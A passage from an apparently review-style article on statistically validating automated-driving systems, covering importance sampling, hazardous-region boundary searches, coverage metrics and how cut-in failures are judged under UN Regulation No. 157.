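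The argument's weak step is to assume that scenarios are equally probable because they are all rare. A scenario that occurs once in a million cut-ins should count a thousand times as much as one that occurs once in a billion. If one vehicle fails in a few scenarios of the first kind and another fails in many of the second, comparing them by volume share can make the first look safer even though it is more likely to fail.

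This could affect the ranking of six production vehicles by Zhou and colleagues, who fitted a simple model to each vehicle's cruise control and simulated it. The vehicle with the smallest dangerous share also aimed for the shortest time gap to the car ahead, 0.47 seconds. They attribute its good result partly to its strong reaction to differences in speed. But if the starting speeds of both cars are spread evenly over 0 to 40 m/s, they differ by 13 m/s on average, far more than in ordinary following. A strong reaction to speed differences therefore greatly improves a vehicle's result in this test, and a test weighted by real traffic might rank the vehicles differently.

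### From volume to probability

The probability of failure weights each variant by how common it is:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 otherwise, and f(x) is the exposure density, which is high where variants are common in real traffic. The volume share is the same integral with a constant f(x). Leaving out probabilities is therefore equivalent to assuming that all variants are equally common.

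The box from the cut-in experiment shows how much this assumption can matter. The table compares the box with three invented kinds of traffic. In each, the probability densities of the gap and of the other car's speed rise linearly from zero at one end of the range to a maximum at the other. All durations are equally common, and the three parameters are independent.

| Assumed traffic | Share of cut-ins inside the box |
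|---|---|
| All variants equally common | 7.1% |
| Mostly long gaps and small speed differences | 0.64% |
| Mostly short gaps and small speed differences | 4.4% |
| Mostly short gaps and large speed differences | 20% |

The volume share overstates the probability of failure by a factor of eleven in the first invented kind of traffic and understates it by a factor of almost three in the last.

The value of p applies to one cut-in. To get the number of failures per kilometre, engineers multiply it by the number of cut-ins per kilometre. Zhao and colleagues' recordings, for example, contain one lane change in front of a faster vehicle every 7.64 miles (12.3 km).

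This multiplication also removes the dependence on the ranges. Suppose 1,000 cut-ins with gaps of 30 to 110 m occur in 10,000 km, and 0.64 per cent of them, or 6.4, fall inside the box. If extending the range to 190 m adds 500 cut-ins, the box's share drops to 0.43 per cent, but the vehicle still meets 6.4 hazardous cut-ins in 10,000 km. Replacing the gap with its reciprocal doesn't change this count either, because the density changes with the scale.

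Severity belongs inside the integral because it varies from one failure to another. If s(x) is the harm that a failure in scenario x causes, and λ is the number of such scenarios per kilometre, the expected harm per kilometre is

λ ∫ I(x) s(x) f(x) dx

In Zhao and colleagues' study, s(x) is the probability that a crash causes at least moderate injury to someone in the automated vehicle, and it rises with the speed difference at impact. Including s(x) could change the result for the cut-in region considerably, because Wu and colleagues count near misses as failures, and many of those would harm nobody.

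### How importance sampling works

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, simulate them and count the failures. The number of tests this takes is

n = (z/r)² × (1 − p)/p

where r is the relative error that engineers will accept and z depends on the confidence they want. For an error of 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, z is 1.645 and the formula reduces to about 30/p. In other words, engineers must run tests until they have seen about 30 failures. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, point out that a failure probability of one in a billion would need 100 billion samples for a relative error below 10 per cent.

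Importance sampling reaches the same answer with fewer tests. It produces failures more often than traffic does, then corrects for having done so.

1. Engineers choose a second density, g(x), that is high where they expect failures.
2. They multiply and divide the integral by g(x), which leaves its value unchanged: p = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx.
3. In this form, p is the average of I(x) × f(x)/g(x) over scenarios that follow g instead of f. They therefore draw n scenarios from g and simulate each one.
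4. They give every failure the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), add up the weights and divide by n.

A failure that the sampling made a hundred times more common than it is in traffic thus counts as one hundredth of a failure.

In the traffic where 0.64 per cent of cut-ins fall inside the box, about six of 1,000 tests that follow traffic would land there. Engineers could instead draw 500 tests from inside the box and 500 from outside, keeping the proportions of real traffic within each group. Each test inside the box then has a weight of 0.0064/0.5 = 0.0128, and each test outside has a weight of 0.9936/0.5 = 1.9872. If all 500 tests inside fail and all 500 outside pass, half of all tests have failed, but the weighted estimate of the failure rate is 500 × 0.0128/1,000 = 0.0064, or 0.64 per cent.

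If a single test outside the box also fails, it adds 1.99/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, which raises the estimate by almost a third. Large weights like this make an estimate unstable, and they arise where g is low but traffic is common and the vehicle fails.

The estimate is right on average only if g is above zero wherever traffic can produce a failure. If engineers draw every test from the box, they miss any failures outside it, and the estimate is too low. One protection that Corso and colleagues describe is to draw some tests from the real traffic density, which limits how unstable the estimate can become. If a tenth of the tests come from that density, no weight can exceed 10.

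In theory, the perfect choice of g samples only failures, in proportion to how common they are. Every test would then have the weight p, so one test would be enough to estimate p. But engineers would need to know p and the exact region beforehand, so in practice they try to approximate this density as they test.

### Estimates for cars and a runway detector

Zhao and colleagues based their exposure density on recordings from 98 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which contain 403,581 lane changes. The following car was faster in 173,692 of them. They fitted curves to the gap and the time-to-collision, then used the cross-entropy method to shift the sampling density, round by round, towards the simulated lane changes that had ended in a crash. The vehicle under test was a simple computer model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

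Estimating the crash rate to within 20 per cent at 80 per cent confidence would have taken 47 million miles of ordinary driving. The accelerated simulation took about 4,000 miles, a ratio of almost 12,000. Importance sampling accounts for only part of such ratios. For near misses, where the ratio was about 2,800, it reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest came from simulating only the few seconds of each lane change and skipping the miles between them.

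In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial level 2 driver-assistance system made by Comma AI. They ran it in the simulator CARLA on about a kilometre of motorway with five other vehicles, varying the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. They counted a run as a failure if time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

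Norden and colleagues' method searches for failures in stages. It simulates a batch of scenarios, discards those safer than a threshold, makes slightly varied copies of the rest, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The probability of reaching each stage from the one before is large enough to estimate easily, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of failure. The researchers then trained a model on the failures to generate more of them. With that model, they needed about a hundredth of the simulations that plain sampling needs for the same precision. But for events more common than one in a thousand, plain sampling was more efficient than the staged search.

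OpenPilot failed in about one of 10,000 simulations. At the simulated speeds, this is one failure in 1,250 miles if all those miles resemble the simulated motorway. Norden and colleagues could also rank the failures by likelihood. Failures in heavy rain were typically twice as likely as those in direct sunlight, so it would be better to fix the failures in rain first. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so some of the simulated crashes might not happen on the road.

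*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from short scenarios to continuous driving. In the simulation, the surrounding cars mostly behave like real drivers, but a neural network occasionally makes one of them do something dangerous, with a known probability. Most moments in traffic contain no danger and are not useful for training the network, so Feng, Sun and colleagues removed them from its training data, eliminating 99.8 per cent of all time steps in the basic experiment.

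In that experiment, a simulated vehicle drove 400 m on a two-lane motorway. In hostile traffic, it crashed in about one of every 310 drives. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the rate in normal traffic, one crash in 6.3 million drives. Treating the unweighted rate as the rate in normal traffic would have overstated the danger by a factor of about 20,000. Using hostile traffic reduced the number of tests needed from 190 million to 91,000 on average.

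Feng, Sun and colleagues then put a real car, driven by the Autoware system, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They obtained crash rates accurate to 30 per cent after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With normal traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track. Their traffic model covers the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

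In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used the method closest to a failure-region search. They tested a neural network that detects runways for a landing aircraft, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. They used a surrogate model to choose the tests, aiming to explore unknown areas, locate the edges of failure regions more precisely and sample likely failures.

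The network failed in 571 of 999 tests, or 57.2 per cent. Moss and colleagues then used the surrogate to predict the outcome at each point on a fine grid and weighted each point by how often it should occur in landings. The resulting probability of failure was 0.58 per cent, about a hundredth of the failure rate in the tests. Errors in the surrogate directly affect this estimate. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method was off by less than 1 per cent, but those problems had only two parameters.

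More recent work mostly keeps this arithmetic and changes how engineers choose tests. *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* (2025) rates concrete scenarios before any test has run, using both their exposure (their probability in real driving) and their hazard characteristics. It then looks for a representative set that covers the whole logical scenario, for example a cut-in. Zhou and colleagues' volume method leaves out exposure. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* reported that staged methods like that of Norden and colleagues have reached industry.

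### Where the exposure data run out

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations, but not the amount of traffic data that engineers need for f(x). The data are scarcest for extreme behaviour, where most failures occur.

Zhao and colleagues' figures show how little data there is on lane changes dangerous enough to cause a crash. The 47 million miles correspond to 6.2 million lane changes in front of a faster vehicle. For their chosen accuracy, the formula for plain sampling requires about 41 crashes, which implies that the modelled vehicle crashes in roughly one of every 150,000 such lane changes. The recordings contain about 174,000, so they would include only about one that was dangerous enough to cause a crash. The estimated crash rate therefore depends almost entirely on the curves that Zhao and colleagues fitted to the milder lane changes.

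Curves that fit the milder cases equally well can give different probabilities for the extreme ones. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential curve and a Pareto curve fitted the reciprocal of time-to-collision almost equally well, and they chose the exponential for simplicity. A Pareto curve falls more slowly. As an illustration, the probability of a value above twelve times the mean is 6 in a million under an exponential curve and 209 in a million, or 34 times as high, under a Pareto curve with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1.

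Exposure also varies from place to place. The recordings come from Ann Arbor, Michigan, as do the data behind *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, a forerunner of Feng, Sun and colleagues' study. An estimate for Ann Arbor may not hold for a German motorway without a speed limit. Traffic also changes with the season, new speed limits and the kinds of vehicle on the road. Zhao and colleagues excluded gaps above 75 m, so their data could not provide a density for the upper 44 per cent of the gap range in Wu and colleagues' scenario.

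The ADS can also change the exposure. Zhao and colleagues take the automated vehicle's speed at the cut-in from recordings of human drivers. An ADS that keeps a longer distance to the car ahead leaves more room for other vehicles to move into, so it may experience more cut-ins than a human driver, with different gaps. A software update that changes the following distance would therefore change both the region and f(x), so engineers could not simply reuse the old density.

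Traffic models can match real crash statistics, at least locally. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a model of one roundabout that produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with a real rate of 1.21. The mix of crash types and severities also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence that the model reproduces rare human behaviour at that roundabout, but weaker evidence about the safety of an automated vehicle, which may fail in situations that never appear in crash reports because human drivers handle them easily.

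### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

Engineers can respond to poor exposure data by calculating how much the result depends on the data. This takes little computation, because a new exposure density changes the weights but not the outcome of any simulation. They could use the same 1,000 tests of the cut-in to calculate the probability of failure for all three invented kinds of traffic, and report a range of 0.64 to 20 per cent. If the acceptable limit lies above the whole range, the uncertainty about traffic does not affect the decision. If the limit lies within the range, they need better data on gaps and speeds. The calculation becomes unreliable when a density gives much weight to places with few tests.

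Bounds go further because they cover every density that satisfies some condition. The simplest condition limits how far the assumed density can be too low. If engineers are confident that no variant in the region is more than three times as common as they assumed, they can put the true probability at no more than 1.9 per cent, three times the estimate of 0.64 per cent.

They can also drop the assumption that the parameters are independent, which is doubtful if drivers who cut in close also tend to do it quickly. In the first invented kind of traffic, 5.4 per cent of cut-ins have a gap within the limits of the box, so at most 5.4 per cent can lie inside it, however gap, speed and duration are related. This bound is more than eight times the estimate that assumes independence, but it requires only data on gaps.

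Recordings can put an upper limit on a region's share of cut-ins even when none of them falls inside the region. If none of 174,000 recorded cut-ins does, the share is below 3/174,000, or one in 58,000, at 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that the recordings are independent and come from the same kind of traffic that the vehicle will meet.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) points to a more general approach called distributional robustness. Engineers define a set of densities around the one they assumed and calculate the highest probability of failure within that set. They still have to choose the size of the set. A small set may exclude the density of real traffic, and a very large one makes almost any vehicle look unacceptable.

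Some comparisons need no exposure data. If the hazardous region after a software update lies entirely inside the old one, the updated vehicle does not fail in any variant that the old version handled, so its probability of failure in this scenario is no higher than before for any exposure density that applies to both versions. If the region has moved, the update may have made failures more common even if the new region is smaller, and exposure data are needed to find out.

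## The view that a region marks the limit of safe operation

Poor exposure data matter less if the vehicle never drives in the conditions where it fails. Some engineers therefore focus on the edge of a hazardous region. The manufacturer narrows the operational design domain to exclude the region, where the automated driving system fails, and claims that the vehicle is safe outside it.

If the region's edge marks the limit of safe operation, a small error in its position puts failing variants among those that the manufacturer declares safe, though the same error may barely change an estimated probability of failure. Engineers must therefore locate the edge accurately, and they also need grounds for calling the untested variants beyond it safe.

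### Searching for the edge

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, searched directly for the edge of the hazardous region. In their scenario, three cars drive in a line at the same speed, with the automated vehicle in the middle, and the first car brakes suddenly. The parameters are the first car's deceleration, the gap behind it and the shared speed. With forty values for each, there are 64,000 variants. The automated vehicle follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that calculates acceleration from the vehicle's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds.

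The search has four steps.

1. It simulates 640 variants and trains a neural network to predict the lowest time-to-collision in a run. It adds three more batches of 640, mostly from parts of the space where the predictions are poor or the results vary widely.
2. From 640 random starting points, it moves step by step in the direction in which the predicted time-to-collision falls fastest. This is gradient descent, and it needs no further simulation.
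3. It records the points where the predicted value drops to zero, which means a collision.
4. It fits a smooth surface through these points. The surface gives a limiting speed for each combination of gap and deceleration.

The search used only 2,560 simulations, or 4 per cent of the variants. Wang and colleagues then checked the surface against simulator results for all 64,000. On the hazardous side were 97.42 per cent of the collisions and 0.29 per cent of the safe variants.

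The other 2.58 per cent of the collisions matter most for a claim of safety, because they lie on the side declared safe. If 6,400 of the 64,000 variants were collisions, for example, about 165 would lie on that side, or about one in 350 of the variants there. Wang and colleagues could measure this error because their driving model is a formula that takes little compute, so they could run every variant. For a complete ADS in a detailed simulator, the search is meant to avoid doing that.

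They also add a buffer, which they call a safety tolerance zone, on the safe side of the surface. It is wider where the time-to-collision changes more steeply. A vehicle entering it could issue a warning or change its plan early. A buffer can allow for small errors in the edge's position, but it does not protect against failures far from the edge.

Such failures are possible because the surface has only one limiting speed for each gap and deceleration, which assumes that the vehicle is safe at every lower speed. Wiedemann 99, a second driving model that Wang and colleagues tested, gives some reason to doubt this assumption. It switches between driving modes at fixed thresholds, and some variants switched to emergency braking late because the speed and distance conditions both had to be met. Software with many such thresholds could also fail in a separate range of speeds below the limiting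 speed, which a single surface could not represent.

### Edges defined by a probability

Wang and colleagues treat each variant as either a collision or safe. In more detailed simulators, the same variant can turn out differently from run to run. CARLA moves pedestrians at random, for example, and a neural network may respond very differently to two almost identical images. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls a region unsafe if more than a chosen share of the tests in it fail, and sets that share at 10 per cent.

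Their method, MLCSHE, looks for the conditions in which errors by one machine-learning component endanger the vehicle. They applied it to the obstacle detector of Pylot, an open-source ADS, in CARLA. Each test combines a scenario with an invented output of the detector. Seven parameters, including the weather and the shape of the road, describe the scenario, and 11 describe each of up to two objects in the invented output, for a total of up to 29. A test fails if Pylot comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead.

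MLCSHE evolves scenarios and detector outputs as two separate populations and combines them for each simulation. To estimate how close a test is to the edge, it calculates a confidence interval for the share of nearby finished tests that failed. The test's score is the distance from 10 per cent to the farther end of this interval, divided by 0.9. A low score means the test is probably near the edge. With few tests nearby, the interval is wide and the score is high.

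With 1,300 simulations, MLCSHE found an average of 167 distinct tests with a score below 0.10, compared with 67 for a standard genetic algorithm and fewer than one for random search. Looser limits gave higher counts, but these are less meaningful because, with a limit of 0.20, a test counts as close to the edge even if it is one of ten in its neighbourhood and none of the ten failed. No method reached a score of 0.01, which by the scoring formula would take roughly 4,300 tests in a single neighbourhood, more than three times the whole budget.

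An edge set at a 10 per cent failure rate also supports only a weak claim, since up to one test in ten may fail on the safe side. A limit of 0.1 per cent would be more useful, but engineers would need about 3,000 random tests in one neighbourhood without a failure to show at 95 per cent confidence that it meets that limit.

Sharifi and colleagues intend the region's edge to be used by a safety monitor, which watches the component during driving and triggers a fallback, such as stopping on the hard shoulder, when the vehicle gets close to that edge. The search varies the detector's output directly, so the edge does not depend on one version of the detector. They point out that an edge found by testing a particular component becomes invalid when engineers retrain that component.

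### What justifies a claim about untested variants

Even thousands of safe tests check only individual variants of a scenario, but the claim that a region marks the limit of safe operation also covers the untested variants between them. Engineers can justify extending the results to those variants with a mathematical proof, a known shape of the safe region, a limit on how fast the safety metric can change, or random sampling.

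A proof is the strongest justification for this view. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) reviews the main technique, reachability analysis, which calculates every position that the vehicles could reach within a given time. If the automated vehicle's possible positions never overlap with anyone else's, no collision can occur in the model, even in untested variants. But the proof applies to the real vehicle only as far as the model matches it. Sharifi and colleagues add that the available methods for neural networks handle only certain simple controllers, not the networks used for perception. The methods are also conservative, sometimes so much that they leave little or no safe region.

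The shape of the safe region can help if it is convex, which means that every point on a straight line between two safe points is also safe. Simple car-following has this property. Suppose the car ahead holds a constant speed, and the automated vehicle waits τ seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a. With a speed difference of Δv, it avoids a collision if

gap ≥ τΔv + Δv²/(2a)

The right-hand side is a curve that bends upwards, so the region above it is convex. With τ = 1 second and a = 6 m/s², the vehicle needs a gap of 2.3 m at a speed difference of 2 m/s and 18.3 m at 10 m/s. Halfway between these two safe variants, the speed difference is 6 m/s and the gap is 10.3 m, which is more than the 9 m needed.

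The hazardous region is not convex in this example, so a variant that lies between two failures can be safe. Gaps of 2.2 m and 18.2 m at the same speed differences are both too short, but the variant halfway between them is safe.

A single threshold in the software can make the set of safe conditions non-convex. Suppose the vehicle waits two seconds instead of one when the speed difference is below 5 m/s. It is safe with a gap of 7 m at 3 m/s and with 9.1 m at 6 m/s. On the straight line between these two points, the gap at 4.8 m/s is 8.3 m, but the vehicle needs 11.5 m. Engineers who rely on convexity therefore need to know how the software behaves, which they cannot learn from safe tests alone.

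If engineers know how fast the score can change, they can infer from a safe run that nearby variants are also safe, whatever the region's shape. Suppose the score in Wu and colleagues' cut-in, where the threshold is 0.8, is known never to change by more than 0.05 per metre of gap. If a run scores 0.5, all variants within 6 m of its gap are safe, provided nothing else changes. If it scores 0.79, that distance is only 0.2 m, so tests must be much closer together near the edge of the region.

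The limit on how steeply the score can change is hard to know. The steepest change between finished tests gives only a lower estimate, because the score may change more steeply somewhere between them. Wang and colleagues found that time-to-collision changes most steeply near the edge, where the claim depends most on the limit. If a software threshold makes the score jump, there is no such limit.

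Random sampling requires no knowledge of the software. If engineers draw 3,000 variants at random from the area they consider safe and none fails, they can claim at 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of the area is hazardous. This does not show that any particular untested variant is safe. The tests must also be new, because those run during the search were not a random sample of the area.

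### Why a surrogate's prediction is weaker

A surrogate can predict an outcome for every point in the parameter space, but its predictions between tests depend on its assumptions about how smoothly the outcome varies. A map of these predictions may therefore give the impression that untested points have results.

Wang and colleagues trained their surrogate on one in every 25 variants. If those were evenly spread, they would be about three grid steps apart in each direction, so a pocket of failures two steps wide could fit between them. The training data near the pocket would then include only safe runs, and the surrogate would probably predict that the pocket is safe too. A low average error does not rule this out, because a small pocket hardly changes the average.

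Some surrogates also estimate their own uncertainty, but that estimate rests on the same assumptions as their predictions. Engineers can still use a surrogate to estimate where the edge is. If they then run simulations at random points on the supposedly safe side, the guarantee comes from those simulations and holds even if the surrogate is wrong.

### How much of the space the tests cover

Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues give a formula for how much of a parameter space the tests have verified. They assign each test a small box in which its result is taken to hold. If the box extends a distance wᵢ on either side of the test in parameter i, its volume is

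V₀ = 2w₁ × 2w₂ × … × 2wₙ

The scenario-volume coverage ratio is the combined volume of the boxes around safe tests, counting overlaps once, divided by the volume of the whole space. Untested space lowers this ratio but not the volume share used as a safety score.

The cut-in space that Wu and colleagues searched has a volume of 800. Suppose each test result holds for gaps within 1 m, speeds within 0.5 m/s and durations within 0.05 seconds of the tested values. Each test then covers a volume of 0.2, so full coverage takes at least 4,000 tests. The 2,750 runs in their search could cover at most 69 per cent of the space, and probably cover much less because they are unevenly spread. Halving all three margins raises the minimum to 32,000 tests. Adding a parameter with two settings, such as a dry or wet road, doubles that number.

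The weak point is the box size, which the formula sets through the distances wᵢ. These are a "tolerable resolution" that the verification requirement supplies, and Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues say they are optimistically assuming that the field has agreed on such a value. Larger boxes raise the coverage without any new tests. The ratio is therefore evidence of safety only if something justifies the box size, such as a known limit on how fast the metric changes.

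Full coverage may also be impossible because no vehicle could avoid a collision in some variants, such as those where an obstacle appears too close for the vehicle to stop. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues want engineers to confirm separately that these variants have no safe outcome. Reachability analysis can do this by calculating the states from which every possible manoeuvre leads to a collision.

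### Cutting back the ODD

If engineers trust the region's edge, they can exclude the region from the ODD, as Wang and colleagues propose for theirs. This works well when the region depends on conditions that the vehicle can recognise in advance and avoid. For example, if an ADS fails only in heavy rain or above 110 km/h, the manufacturer can exclude rain or limit the speed.

The parameters of a cut-in are different because another driver chooses them. An ODD cannot usefully exclude "cars that cut in 31 to 49 m ahead", since the vehicle cannot prevent such cut-ins and is already outside its ODD by the time it recognises one. In Wu and colleagues' two published cases, contact would come about 1.9 seconds after the lane change begins, which is too soon to hand control to a person. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, allows a takeover request to run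 for up to four seconds before it must become more urgent.

The manufacturer must therefore restrict something that the vehicle controls. If the vehicle drove at 25 m/s and the other cars behaved as before, the time to contact would rise from 4.9 seconds to 21 seconds in the first case and 9.8 seconds in the second. But Wu and colleagues fixed the automated vehicle's speed at 30 m/s, so their region provides no evidence about driving at 25 m/s. The restriction creates a new scenario that needs its own search, and a slower vehicle may have more trouble with faster traffic from behind.

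### Comparison with a careful driver

Some cut-ins are so close that no driver could avoid a collision. If a region's edge separates collisions from safe runs, the region contains both these cut-ins and ones that the ADS handles badly. The two need different responses, because engineers can fix the ADS's software but can't control how other people drive.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a vehicle's automated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that a collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver would avoid it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's safety evaluation framework uses the same kind of comparison, with a competent and careful driver.

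*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable" numerically. A collision is foreseeable if the probability of encountering the situation on the road exceeds a threshold. To decide what is preventable, the method can simulate the reference driver many times with the same parameter values and find the range in which the driver is likely enough to avoid a collision. The boundary of that range is the driver's limit, so the driver has a limit like the ADS does. Variants in which the driver avoids a collision and the ADS does not are the clearest evidence against the ADS.

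The driver's edge depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. The table shows the constant deceleration needed to avoid contact in the two published cut-ins for different delays before braking. The values are based on the assumption that braking starts at full strength and that the other car starts to move sideways three seconds into the run.

| Delay after the lane change begins | First case | Second case |
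|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |
| 1 second | 3.7 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds | 8.9 m/s² | 12.9 m/s² |

A driver who brakes after one second can avoid both collisions on a dry road. If the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, avoiding the first collision takes nearly all the braking force the tyres can provide, and braking cannot prevent the second. A half-second difference in the assumed reaction time can therefore change whether a collision counts as avoidable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* likewise finds that the choice of driver model and test criteria affects how much the scenario's parameters influence the result.

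### The published cut-ins under UN Regulation No. 157

The Regulation also contains a formula for cut-ins that needs no simulated driver. The version in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies at up to 130 km/h, so it covers the 108 km/h in Wu and colleagues' scenario. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a supplement adopted in 2025 deals with other matters, mainly lane changes by the automated vehicle itself.

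The system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if three conditions hold:

- The other car is slower and keeps its speed.
- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the reference point.
- At the reference point, time-to-collision is greater than Δv/12 + 0.35 seconds, with Δv in m/s.

The reference point is the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The formula corresponds to a vehicle that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², since eliminating a speed difference of Δv at that rate takes a distance of Δv²/12.

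The thresholds for the two published cases are 0.89 and 1.18 seconds. Halfway through the lane change, time-to-collision is below them, at 0.39 and 0.88 seconds, but the tyre reaches the reference point before the halfway point. The exact moment depends on the car's sideways path, which the published values do not specify, so the table compares two possible paths. In a smooth lane change, the car starts and ends its sideways movement gently. The calculation assumes a 3.5 m wide lane, a 1.8 m wide car that starts in the middle of its lane, and gaps measured from bumper to bumper.

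| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.89 s | 1.18 s |
| Time-to-collision, smooth lane change | 0.72 s | 1.10 s |
| Time-to-collision, constant sideways speed | 0.89 s | 1.22 s |
| Visible beforehand, smooth lane change | 1.15 s | 0.78 s |
| Visible beforehand, constant sideways speed | 0.97 s | 0.66 s |

With a smooth lane change, both cases fall below the threshold, so the formula does not require the system to avoid a collision. With a constant sideways speed, the first case exceeds the threshold by 0.004 seconds, and the requirement just applies. The second also exceeds its threshold, but the movement has not yet been visible long enough for the requirement to apply. No sideways path can bring the second case under the requirement, because time-to-collision is down to 1.17 seconds once the movement has been visible for 0.72 seconds. If Wu and colleagues measured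 the gap between the centres of the cars, both cases would fall clearly below their thresholds.

The two runs are therefore weak evidence that the system would break this rule, and they may have been near misses rather than collisions. But the formula does not show that the system is safe, because the system must still act to minimise risk in cut-ins that the formula leaves out. For those cut-ins, the 2021 version sets the standard as a competent and careful human driver. The decelerations show that braking within a second of the start of the lane change would have prevented contact in both cases.

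The same threshold can also produce the opposite label. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses the threshold as a safety metric and classes the vehicle as unsafe when time-to-collision is below it. That reasonably describes how dangerous the situation is, but the Regulation's formula does not require the vehicle to avoid the collision when time-to-collision is below the threshold.

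The box around the two cases contains some cut-ins where the Regulation requires the system to avoid a collision and others where it does not. At the corner with the longer gap and the faster car, time-to-collision at the reference point is more than three seconds, so a collision there would clearly break the rule. At the opposite corner, the vehicles draw level before the other car's tyre has crossed the marking. Assuming a smooth lane change, the formula requires the system to avoid a collision in about 45 per cent of the box. An engineer who calls the whole box "unsafe" groups collisions that break the rule with collisions that do not, so a second boundary is needed inside the region to separate them.

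## The view that a found region proves only that a failure exists

Sceptics conclude only that the vehicle can fail in this scenario, since an algorithm looked for failures and found some. Reading the hazardous region as a single fault, a probability or a limit of safe operation requires something the search did not supply, such as a diagnosis, traffic data or a reason to trust untested variants.

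People who hold this view argue that a search for failures can show that a vehicle fails, but not how safe it is. They also doubt simulator results, because a vehicle that crashes in a simulator might not crash on a road.

### What a search for failures can show

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks for an algorithm that tests a system in simulation. Applied to cut-ins, they are:

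- Falsification: find any cut-in in which the vehicle violates a safety requirement.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the violation with the highest probability in real traffic.
- Failure probability estimation: calculate how probable a violation is across all cut-ins.

Falsification is the only task that doesn't need a model of how often each cut-in occurs, and it is complete once one failure is found. Falsification methods also tend to converge on a single failure and leave other potential failures unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). A failure-region search explores more widely, but without exposure data it only produces a longer list of counterexamples. Engineers who need more than that can estimate the failure probability, which Moss and colleagues point out can accomplish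 the other two tasks as well.

One collision refutes the absolute claim "The vehicle hits no car that cuts in within these ranges", however many other runs were safe. Corso and colleagues note that a single counterexample is enough to refute a safety property, which states that a bad event never happens. A run that ends can't refute a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the vehicle reaching its exit, because the event could still occur later.

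Many claims in a safety case, however, allow for some failures. "The vehicle fails in fewer than one in a million cut-ins" can be true even if one cut-in leads to a collision, or if a whole region of cut-ins does, as long as cut-ins in that region are rare enough.

### Why the number of failures does not measure safety

A vehicle with 200 found failures is not necessarily more dangerous than one with 20, as *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) shows. They tested Autoware Mini, a compact version of the Autoware driving system, in a scenario where a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. They ran six three-hour searches with each of four search methods. The table counts only failures that held up in CARLA, the more detailed of their two simulators for this system.

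| Search method | Tests per search (mean) | Failures per search (mean) | Lowest and highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 | 5 and 35 |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 | 32 and 150 |
| Detailed simulator with a surrogate model | 310 | 164 | 124 and 198 |
| Both simulators combined | 410 | 247 | 166 and 289 |

The vehicle and the scenario were the same throughout, but the average number of failures found differed by a factor of 15 between methods. Of the searches that used only the detailed simulator, one found 32 failures and another found 150. Dividing by the number of tests does not remove the difference, because 10 per cent of tests failed in the first search and 39 per cent in the second.

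A search can find few failures because the vehicle is safe or because the search is poor. A manufacturer that improves its search may find more failures in a new software version than in the old one, even if the new version is safer.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, has criticised safety arguments based on testing for years. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation Paper* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) collects lessons from credible and faulty safety arguments, mainly for automated road vehicles. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) concludes that schemes meant to make up for the high cost of testing, such as releasing vehicles in phases, will not work as their supporters hope. In slides on safety engineering, Koopman (2024) calls the idea of proving safety by brute-force testing a "pervasive narrative" and lists what it leaves out, including hazard analysis, risk mitigation and feedback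 from vehicles in use.

Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, also rejects the car industry's usual definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. He compares it to food that is non-toxic but not necessarily edible. By his standard, even finding and repairing every failure would not be enough for a safety case.

### From the simulator to a test track

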